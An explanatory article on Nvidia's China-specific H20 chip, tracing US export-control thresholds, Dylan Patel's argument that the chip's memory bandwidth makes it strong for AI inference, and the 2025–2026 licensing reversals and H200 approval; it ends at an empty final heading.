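# Dylan Patel on Nvidia's H20 and the Dispute over AI Chips Made for China

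## How US export rules led Nvidia to design the H20

The H20 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence (AI) that Nvidia, the dominant American maker of such chips, built for customers in China. US export rules bar Nvidia from selling its best processors to China without a licence, so the company designed the H20 to fall just under the limits that the US government announced in October 2023. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, disclosed the chip about three weeks later. He argued that it was weak on the measure the rules limited but strong at running AI models, and his argument became one of the main technical grounds for restricting it. Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then reversed course in July.

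Patel is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry from the factory to the cloud data centre. SemiAnalysis says it was a solo venture in 2020 and has since grown into a team. The firm sells its research to subscribers. Only the first few paragraphs of its article on the H20, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), by Patel, Nishball and Xie, are free. The rest, including a revised forecast of Nvidia's quarterly results, is behind a paywall.

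### Training, inference and what a chip needs for each

AI chips are used for training and inference. Training creates a model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers for users.

Engineers measure a chip's calculating speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), and one teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion FLOPS. A chip has to fetch a model's numbers from memory before it can multiply them, so too little memory or too little bandwidth (how much data the chip can read from memory per second) can slow the processor. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. Large models run across many chips at once, so the chips also need an interconnect, the set of links through which they exchange data.

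Calculating speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Most of the H20 dispute follows from that difference, because the US rules restricted calculating speed.

### The 2022 rule and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it passed two thresholds together:

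- a transfer rate to and from other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), adding up both directions over all connections;
- a processing score of at least 4,800, which exporters got by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, ran at 312 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). That gives it a score of 4,992, only 4 percent over the limit. The A100's successor, the H100, runs at about 990 TFLOPS and scores more than three times the limit.

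The rule covered only chips that exceeded both the processing power and interconnect limits, so a chip could have any amount of processing power if its links to other chips stayed under 600 GB/s. Officials had seen this possibility but discounted it. Government sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that they had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed Nvidia would take the usual several years to design a new chip for China. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, they did not know that Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses on the A100 to slow its interconnect without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800.

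The H800, the H100's counterpart for the Chinese market, also took some minor re-engineering. Lenovo Press's product guide for the plug-in card version lists only two differences from the H100: the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's chip-to-chip link, and performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI. The card has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 128 GB/s over its ordinary server connection, for a total of 528 GB/s, which is under the 600 GB/s limit. Its processing score works out to roughly 12,100, two and a half times the limit on processing power.

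For about a year Nvidia sold these chips to China legally and in bulk. CSIS puts Nvidia's disclosed sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023 at over $9 billion, though that total includes some chips with little use in AI. The Fierce Sensors article *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs* cites a SemiAnalysis figure of hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s. The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on H800s. Former officials told CSIS that people inside the government knew by December 2022 that the rules had failed, but the government didn't fix them until October 2023.

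### The 2023 rule

BIS announced the fix on 17 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. It dropped the interconnect threshold, so slowing a chip's links no longer helped it avoid the controls. In one reply to a commenter in the official document, the bureau wrote that it was keeping this transfer-rate test, but the control text that exporters have to follow does not include it. The National Law Review's summary also records its removal.

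In place of the old pair, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced two measures with exact formulas:

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and AI models consist largely of this operation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so in practice 2 × MacTOPS is the TFLOPS figure on the data sheet. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800 either way.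 If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts. Exporters must use "dense" speeds, not the "sparse" ones that chips reach by skipping zeros. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists the sparse figure, 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which has to be halved before applying the rule.

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the processor. BIS added the density limit because it foresaw that Chinese buyers could combine many small chips, each under the processing limit, to match the power of the restricted ones. Under the density limit, even a chip with modest performance must be large for what it does, which makes combining many of them expensive.

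BIS then set two tiers. A data-centre chip in the upper tier needs a licence, which the bureau presumes it will refuse for China. For a chip in the lower tier, the exporter can notify BIS and ship if the government raises no objection within 25 days. The H20 comes out like this:

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density | H20 (2,368 and about 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any | too slow |
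| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | not dense enough |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | too slow, by 32 points |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | not dense enough |

The H20 meets none of the four tests, so in 2023 this control did not require a licence or notification for it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) still listed the chip as below the BIS threshold in February 2025.

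### The H20's numbers

*GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, on ArthurChiao's Blog, lists the H20 at 148 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers. Multiplying either rate by its bit length gives the processing figure of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold.

The H20 is a cut-down chip from the same Hopper generation as the H100, whose die measures 814 square millimetres. If Nvidia used that die for the H20, the density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the threshold of 3.2. At this level of performance, a die under 740 square millimetres would have put the chip over that threshold. The formula counts the whole area of the die, including circuits that Nvidia has switched off, so disabling parts of a big chip was a natural way to comply.

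These figures come from secondary sources. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer posting as 12150073 asked for an official data sheet and was referred to the sales team. The published numbers are consistent with each other and with the rule, which makes them somewhat more credible.

| | H20 | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers, dense | 148 TFLOPS | about 990 TFLOPS |
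| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Performance density | about 2.9 | about 19.5 |
| Memory | 96 GB HBM3 | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| NVLink interconnect | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H100 calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20. (Fierce Sensors reported "nearly 20 times", which the data sheets do not support.) Nvidia seems to have slowed the H20 both by removing cores and by limiting the special units that do AI's matrix calculations. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, reports that the chip has 41 percent fewer cores than the top H100. That alone would leave well over half the speed, but the H20 has 15 percent. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use the matrix units, it keeps about two thirds of the H100's speed. So most of the cut must have fallen on the matrix units,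 whose output determines the chip's score under the export rule.

Given BIS's aims, this was a real restriction, because it made training a large model much more expensive. Mujtaba gives a price of around $12,000 per H20, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. Matching the raw arithmetic speed of one H100 would take nearly seven H20s, which would cost about $80,000 before the extra servers and electricity.

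The H20 has the H100's full interconnect, more than twice as fast as the H800 card's, because the 2023 rule no longer limited it. It also has a fifth more memory than the H100 and reads from it about a fifth faster. Neither rule restricted memory capacity or bandwidth. In 2022 BIS expressly excluded links to "volatile memories", the category that includes HBM, from its transfer-rate test, and in 2023 neither formula had a term for memory. Nvidia could therefore add any amount of memory bandwidth without changing the chip's score.

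The bureau's stated reasons help explain the gap. It wrote in the 2023 rule that chips below the old limits could still offer nearly comparable capability for training AI models, and its discussion of the new thresholds repeatedly refers to training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* later criticised the controls mainly for concentrating on training hardware and leaving China free to buy chips suited to inference.

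### Disclosure and sales

SemiAnalysis published its article on 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule took effect. It described three chips for China, the H20 and the smaller L20 and L2, and reported that Nvidia already had product samples and would begin mass production within a month. Patel and his co-authors said they were surprised, because they had thought the October rule closed every loophole they could imagine. They wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density". The thresholds support that description, at least for the H20. They also wrote that one of the three chips was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference with large language models, and identified it in their headline as the H20.

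The sourcing was thin. Patel told Fierce Sensors that the information came from a "Taiwan source" and did not elaborate, and Nvidia declined to comment on the report. Star Market Daily, a Chinese outlet, described the same chips, citing its own unnamed sources. The H20 later went on sale, which confirmed the report. According to Mujtaba, Nvidia began taking orders in February 2024.

The number of H20s Nvidia sold is less certain. The usual figure is about one million shipped to China in 2024. TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), a summary of an interview with Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, gives "over one million". This is an outside estimate from an organisation that favours tighter controls, and Nvidia's own count may differ. At $12,000 each, a million chips would have brought in about $12 billion. That price is consistent with the Institute for Progress' *The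 H20 Problem*, which values a later batch of 1.3 million pending H20s at more than $16 billion, or slightly over $12,000 each. There is even less evidence about individual buyers. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that DeepSeek and its parent company had 30,000 H20s, more than its estimate of their H100s and H800s combined.

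## Why Patel says the H20 is strong at running AI models

Patel gives his fullest free account of the argument in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, from February 2025. He appeared with Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, and compared AI chips on calculating speed, memory and interconnect. The H20 falls short of the H100 only in calculating speed. Patel agreed that this made it a poor chip for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, where "FLOPS is everything". But he thought it was better than the H100 for reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer.

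### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It first processes the prompt, in a phase called prefill. The chip has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can load the model's weights (its internal numbers) from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. Nearly all the time is spent on arithmetic, so the chip's FLOPS determine how fast prefill runs.

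The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a step called decode. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip can't work on them in parallel. For every token, it must read the weights from memory again and do a fairly small amount of arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth determines the speed. Patel pointed out that input and output tokens need the same amount of arithmetic, yet AI companies charge about four times as much for output.

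During decode, the chip also has to read the entire key-value (KV) cache for every token it writes. The cache holds numbers about each earlier token, which the model stores so that it doesn't have to recompute them when it relates a new token to the earlier ones. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, as ChinaTalk correctly says. Lambert described the memory cost as quadratic, but that describes the total work of relating tokens to each other.

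Companies make decode cheaper by serving many users at once. With a batch size of 64, meaning the system handles 64 requests together, one reading of the weights produces 64 tokens instead of one. Batching doesn't reduce reading of the KV cache in the same way, because each user has a separate one.

Reasoning models make the cache a much bigger problem. Before them, Patel said, a long context usually meant a long prompt, such as a pile of documents, and a short answer, so most of the work was prefill. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens in decode, and its cache stays in memory and grows the whole time, which leaves room for fewer users. Patel's example was a server with eight H100s that costs about $16 an hour however many people it serves, so serving fewer users raises the cost per user. The H20 has more memory than the H100, so it can hold more caches, and more bandwidth,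 so it can read them faster.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how much this is worth. It is idealised: it assumes that both chips reach their data-sheet speeds, and at first it ignores the KV cache. Each step of decode then takes the longer of two times:

Reading time = size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Calculating time = 2 × number of parameters × batch size ÷ FLOPS

(As in the export rule's formula, the 2 counts a multiplication and an addition, here for each parameter, or weight.)

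The speeds and bandwidths used in this comparison are solid. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs H20s at large scale. In *Together with SGLang*, its engineers Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list the same figures for the H20. Their figures for the H800, which has the same speed and bandwidth as the H100, also match those used here.

A model with 30 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers has 60 GB of weights, so it fits on either chip. The H20 reads the weights in 15 milliseconds and the H100 in 17.9.

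| Users at once | H20, tokens per second in total | H100, tokens per second in total | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 56 | H20, by 19 percent |
| 16 | 1,067 | 893 | H20, by 19 percent |
| 44 | 2,467 | 2,457 | about equal |
| 128 | 2,467 | 7,147 | H100, 2.9 times |
| 300 | 2,467 | 16,483 | H100, 6.7 times |

At small batches the H20 is about 1.2 times as fast as the H100, which is the ratio of their memory bandwidths (4.0 to 3.35 terabytes per second). The H20 reaches its computing limit at 37 users (148 teraFLOPS ÷ 4.0 terabytes per second), and adding users beyond that doesn't increase its total output of tokens. The H100 overtakes it at 44 users (148 ÷ 3.35) and keeps gaining until about 295. These figures don't depend on the model's size. They also hold for 8-bit weights, because both chips calculate twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and have half as much data to read.

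Patel told Fridman that the H20 had one third of the H100's FLOPS on paper, but the published figure is 15 percent. He may have compared speeds in different number formats, since the H20's 8-bit speed of 296 teraflops is 30 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed. The mistake favours his argument, because with one third of the H100's FLOPS, the H20 would stay ahead of it up to a batch size of about 98.

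### How long contexts move the crossing point

The KV cache limits how many users each chip can serve at once. StepFun's *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from a Chinese AI company about its own model, calculates that Qwen3-32B, which is roughly the size of the model in the example, needs about 1 GB of cache per user at a context of 8,000 tokens. After loading 60 GB of weights, the H20 has 36 GB left, enough for 36 such users, and the H100 has 20 GB, enough for 20. At those limits, the H20 would write about 1,500 tokens per second and the H100 about 840. The H100 runs out of memory before it reaches the batch sizes at which its greater computing power would help. For a model like this on a single chip, Patel's argument is stronger than the 20 percent figure suggests.

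It weakens when the model is spread over many chips, since each then stores only part of the weights and has more room for caches. The design of the model matters even more. StepFun worked out how many operations different models need for each byte of cache that the chip reads. The figure is 32 for Qwen3-235B and 512 for DeepSeek-V3. An H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, against 591 for an H800. Long contexts in Qwen therefore load the H20's memory, its strong side, while long contexts in DeepSeek load its arithmetic. StepFun assumed rents of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800, and calculated what attention (the step that uses the cache) would cost per million output tokens at a context of 32,000:

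| Model | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | $0.185 | $0.527 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.460 | $0.197 |

These are theoretical costs at full utilisation, but the reversal is large. It comes from multi-head latent attention, a method of compressing the cache designed by DeepSeek, whose reasoning model prompted the Fridman interview. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says the method shrinks the cache by about 93.3 percent. It saves memory but requires more arithmetic per byte, so it suits the H20 badly.

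DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design also helps the H20. Each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, and 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. In a large batch, different tokens need different experts, so the chips still have to read most of the weights but do much less arithmetic with them. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates that, for a DeepSeek-type model on sixteen H20s, this raises the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit from 37 to about 670. That figure falls to roughly 225 when attention over 8,000 tokens is included.

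Whether a system reaches that point depends on how engineers divide the work among its chips. In the first arrangement Liu analysed, every chip has to store the whole cache, and memory fills up at about 70 requests. If each chip serves its own users instead, memory can hold about 644 requests, but Liu's figures imply that arithmetic would become the limit at around 390, or 24 per chip. All of these figures are calculated lower bounds, and Liu had not yet tested them against measured serving speeds.

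### Does the 20 percent claim hold up?

Patel and colleagues' calculation of their 2023 figure is behind a paywall. The H20's higher bandwidth alone would give a 19.4 percent gain, close enough to their figure to suggest that bandwidth accounts for most of it. Venkat Somala, a guest author at ChinaTalk, later repeated the figure as 20 percent more tokens per second at peak, but only at low batch sizes. He also said the delay between tokens was 25 percent shorter. Bandwidth alone can't explain that, because it would shorten the delay by only 16 percent.

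There doesn't seem to be a published test of the H20 against the H100 at low batch sizes with the same model and software. Measurements of the H100 alone give some reason to doubt the H20's advantage, because chips often fall far short of their peak bandwidth in decode. Chen's *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 serving one user with a 7-billion-parameter model reached only 27 percent of its peak bandwidth, mainly because of the overhead of launching each operation on the chip. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new type of processor, reports 32 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model spread over four H100s. Where overhead takes up most of the time, the H20's faster memory would increase speed by much less than 20 percent.

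Other evidence supports the emphasis on memory. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. *Llama 3.3 70B · Chip comparison*, a benchmark page from Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, shows the H200 producing 79 to 115 percent more tokens per chip than the H100, depending on how fast each user's answer has to appear.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on H20s, which it says "remain widely deployed". With a single user, a server with eight 141 GB H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second. The best figure reported for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7, or 1.42 times as fast. On the number formats used, the B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak calculating speed but only 1.67 times its bandwidth. The extra calculating speed therefore helped a single user very little. The 1.42 ratio deserves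 some caution, because the B300 figure came from a separate report and the H20 team had tuned its software heavily.

Part of that tuning was speculative decoding, in which a small add-on model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. On a pair of servers, it raised the speed for one user from about 38 tokens per second to between 148 and 174. The method works well at small batch sizes because they leave even an H20 with unused computing capacity.

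### Serving many users

Cheap mass services need large batches, and the H20 falls behind when batches are large. Zhang and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. They used one eight-chip server for prefill and two for decode, and tuned the layout and low-level software to the H20. They reported 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens per second per server, which they believed to be the best results on the H20 at the time.

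Three sources give figures for faster chips. StepFun's paper gives a figure for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's architecture. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the average for DeepSeek's own service. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100s.

| Chip | Conditions | Output tokens per second per chip | Source |
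|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 12 users per chip, under 30 ms per token | 423 | Zhang and colleagues |
| H20 | 32 users per chip, under 50 ms per token | 675 | Zhang and colleagues |
| H20 | 48 users per chip, under 70 ms per token | 714 | Zhang and colleagues |
| H800 | DeepSeek's own service, average | 1,850 | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* |
| Hopper generation | 4,000-token context, under 50 ms per token | 2,324 | *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* |
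| H100 | 2,000-token prompts | about 2,790 | LMSYS |

The faster chips produce roughly 2.6 to 3.9 times the H20's best output, though the set-ups differ in prompt length, software and number of chips. At StepFun's rents, an H800 costs 2.5 times as much as an H20, so on this model the H20 at best roughly matches the faster chips in output per dollar. Zhang and colleagues also saw the H20 reach its arithmetic limit. Drafting more tokens ahead raised throughput by 21 percent with one user per chip but lowered it by 18 percent with 32 users, because the chip had no spare computing capacity for drafts that the model then rejected.

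The H20 is even weaker at prefill. Liu calculates that sixteen H20s running at half their peak would need at least 256 milliseconds to read an 8,000-token prompt, compared with about 38 for sixteen H100s. A service can get around this by dividing the work between different kinds of chips. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a system that assigns the memory-heavy attention step to H20s and the experts to L40S chips, which do more arithmetic per dollar.

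It is unclear how much DeepSeek relied on the H20. *DeepSeek Debates* reported in January 2025 that the company had many more of the chips on order and was already running inference more efficiently on them because of their memory. But the CloudMatrix384 paper describes DeepSeek's service for V3 and R1 as running on H800s, in groups of 32 for prefill and 144 for decode. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek used H20s for other work or added them later. StepFun's analysis would recommend the H800 for these models.

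### Inference as a part of training

Patel's argument also applies to building models. Labs train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Writing the attempts is inference. Patel and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning on the scale of R1 takes a lot of computing power, "especially to generate synthetic data". If so, a chip that is good only at inference can still help a lab make a better model.

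Tests by researchers in China and Hong Kong support this. In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematical problems. Per dollar of rent, the H20 was 2.72 times as efficient as the H800 at writing attempts, and the H800 was 3.12 times as efficient at updating the weights. At their assumed rents of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, one H20 wrote at about 95 percent of an H800's speed but trained at about one-ninth of it. The writing speed is near parity, a little short of a 20 percent lead. The training speed is hard to reconcile with Patel's remark to Fridman that the H20's calculating speed in practice was half of the H100's or even 60 percent.

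The two chips worked best together. For about the same budget, Yan and colleagues could rent 32 H800s, 88 H20s, or 24 of each. The mixed cluster was 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the other two. So a Chinese lab that already owned H800s would have had good reason to buy H20s for training as well as for serving users.

The share of the work that is inference varies with the task. *StreamRL* (2025) describes a system that can put the writing on H20s and the weight updates on H800s in another data centre. It reports that writing takes up a growing share of the time as answers get longer. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, timed a model learning to fix software over many turns in a test environment. Writing and reading text took 54 percent of each training step, and the weight updates took 23 percent. Much of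 the rest was spent starting up the environments.

Gao and colleagues also compared six H20s with two H800s, a set that costs about the same. On mathematical problems with few turns and long chains of reasoning, the H20s needed 49 to 79 percent of the H800s' time. On a game with many turns, the H800s were faster, needing as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time, because the model had to keep reading a growing history and most of the work was prefill. Patel had described "reasoning and agents" together as the new workload that favours memory, but this test suggests that agents that take many short turns run faster on the H800s.

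## The licence requirement of April 2025 and its reversal in July

In February 2025 Patel told Fridman that Nvidia had cancelled H20 orders because it expected a new US restriction. The restriction came two months later, but Chinese companies had already ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to press reports in early April. The reports named ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as the main buyers. The Institute for Progress puts the number of chips at 1.3 million.

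### Orders before the restriction

Patel may have been describing Nvidia's orders to its manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, while the press was describing Chinese companies' orders to Nvidia. Nvidia could have cut its orders to TSMC in January while demand from China was rising. The accounts may also differ partly because DeepSeek released R1 only about two weeks before the Fridman interview, and much of the buying came afterwards.

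Nvidia's accounts fit the large orders better than a general cancellation. In its results for the quarter that began on 27 January, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the restriction. At about $12,000 each, that is some 380,000 chips in ten weeks, twice the weekly pace of 2024 if the estimate of a million chips for that year is right. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it estimated lost sales of about $8 billion for the following quarter. These figures total $15.1 billion, close to the reported $16 billion. If the 1.3 million chips exclude those already delivered, however, the comparable total is only $10.5 billion. Nvidia also still had purchase commitments with its suppliers in April. Patel may have been right about some orders, but Nvidia was plainly not winding down the H20.

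### The notice of 9 April

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. On the same day, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing the next day.

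BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to a company directly, without publishing a rule, so the October 2023 thresholds did not change and the H20 still complied with them. According to Nvidia's filing, the notice covered the H20 and any other chip that achieved its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia could no longer comply by slowing the processor further, because a chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth would need a licence however slowly it calculated. The government now controlled the properties that Patel had said the rules left out. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, received a similar notice for its MI308 chip and forecast charges of up to $800 million.

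The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. US export rules define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. The H20 runs at about 44 teraFLOPS on 32-bit numbers, so around 4,500 of them in one building could qualify. That is a small cluster for a large AI company; according to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek alone had 30,000 H20s.

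Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, quotes a group's claim that Tencent had already put H20s into a site for training a large AI model, which the group considered "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer controls. The group thought the same of the machine on which DeepSeek trained V3. Neither claim is certain, partly because what counts as a supercomputer depends on how tightly the owner packs the chips.

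Nvidia at first forecast charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, because the company found other uses for some of the materials. The charge was an accounting loss on goods Nvidia no longer expected to sell, separate from the $2.5 billion of revenue it missed. Total revenue for the quarter rose 69 percent from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion, but the charge reduced Nvidia's gross margin by about ten percentage points.

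The notice required a licence and did not formally ban sales, but in practice it worked as a ban for the next three months. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter ending 27 July, though it sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China.

### The July assurance

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it licences would be granted. The licence requirement remained in force, so Washington could still delay shipments or attach conditions. It attached a condition within a month.

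Officials connected the decision to rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and many other products. China dominates their supply and had put its own licence requirement on several of them in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had made the H20 part of its trade deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chip as a bargaining counter in the talks with Beijing. Both spoke after the reversal, which came weeks after the trade talks in London but only days after Huang's visit, so it is hard to tell how much the talks and the visit each influenced the decision. Nvidia's argument that sales to China hold back Huawei also had supporters in the White House.

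Lutnick also played down the chip, calling it Nvidia's fourth best. That ranking makes sense for calculating speed, but it doesn't address the concern about memory and interconnect in the April notice. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, raised a similar objection in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July. He argued that the H20 was a powerful and cost-effective chip for inference, well beyond what China could make itself, and that the Commerce Department had been right to stop the sales in April.

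### The 15 percent arrangement

In August the administration said that Nvidia and AMD could sell these chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. (Patel thought the April ban had come in the wrong order, and by September he accepted H20 sales.)

The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute of 2018 bars fees for licence applications. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts on 27 August that the government had not published a regulation to put the payment into effect, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia left the H20 out of its sales forecast. Fortune dates the first licences to July, while Nvidia's annual report,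 *Form 10-K* (2026), gives August, which is probably the better date because Nvidia received the licences.

### Beijing's response

By the time the licences arrived, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from using the H20. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including hidden ways to track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick had made matters worse by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, which some Chinese leaders found insulting.

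Very few H20s reached China under the new licences. Nvidia's annual report puts the revenue at about $60 million, or roughly 5,000 chips at the earlier price. That is less than half a percent of the 1.3 million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered, and less than a tenth of what the single customer outside China had bought. A 15 percent share would have brought the US government about $9 million.

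The slow start to licensing may account for part of this, but Nvidia was ready to sell far more. In August Kress said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if politics allowed. In November she said the large orders had never come, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition within China. So the July reversal did little to increase China's supply of H20s. The April notice had a much bigger effect, because it came while Chinese companies were eager to buy and their government was letting them.

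### Approval of the H200

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, and its memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second is a fifth higher than the H20's. It is better than the H20 at both training and inference.

BIS put the change into effect in January 2026. It had presumed that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China, but it would now review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's figures are about 15,800 and 4,800. A published BIS rule on AI processors now limited memory bandwidth, but the limit was high enough to let through a chip with faster memory than the H20.

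The government's share of the money also took a new form. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan and which must enter the United States before going on to China. The administration may have chosen this indirect route because the Constitution bans taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

Sales were slow to follow. In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence for small amounts of H200s but no revenue from it. By May the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people familiar with the matter. Even so, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China,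 but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible.

Beijing was again holding back Nvidia's chips. In August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences that it decides case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites an account from July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use the Nvidia chips for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. That would leave little room for the H20, whose strength is inference.

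Chinese demand seems to have been strong. By the end of October, according to AsiaOne, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

### Rules and sales in late 2026

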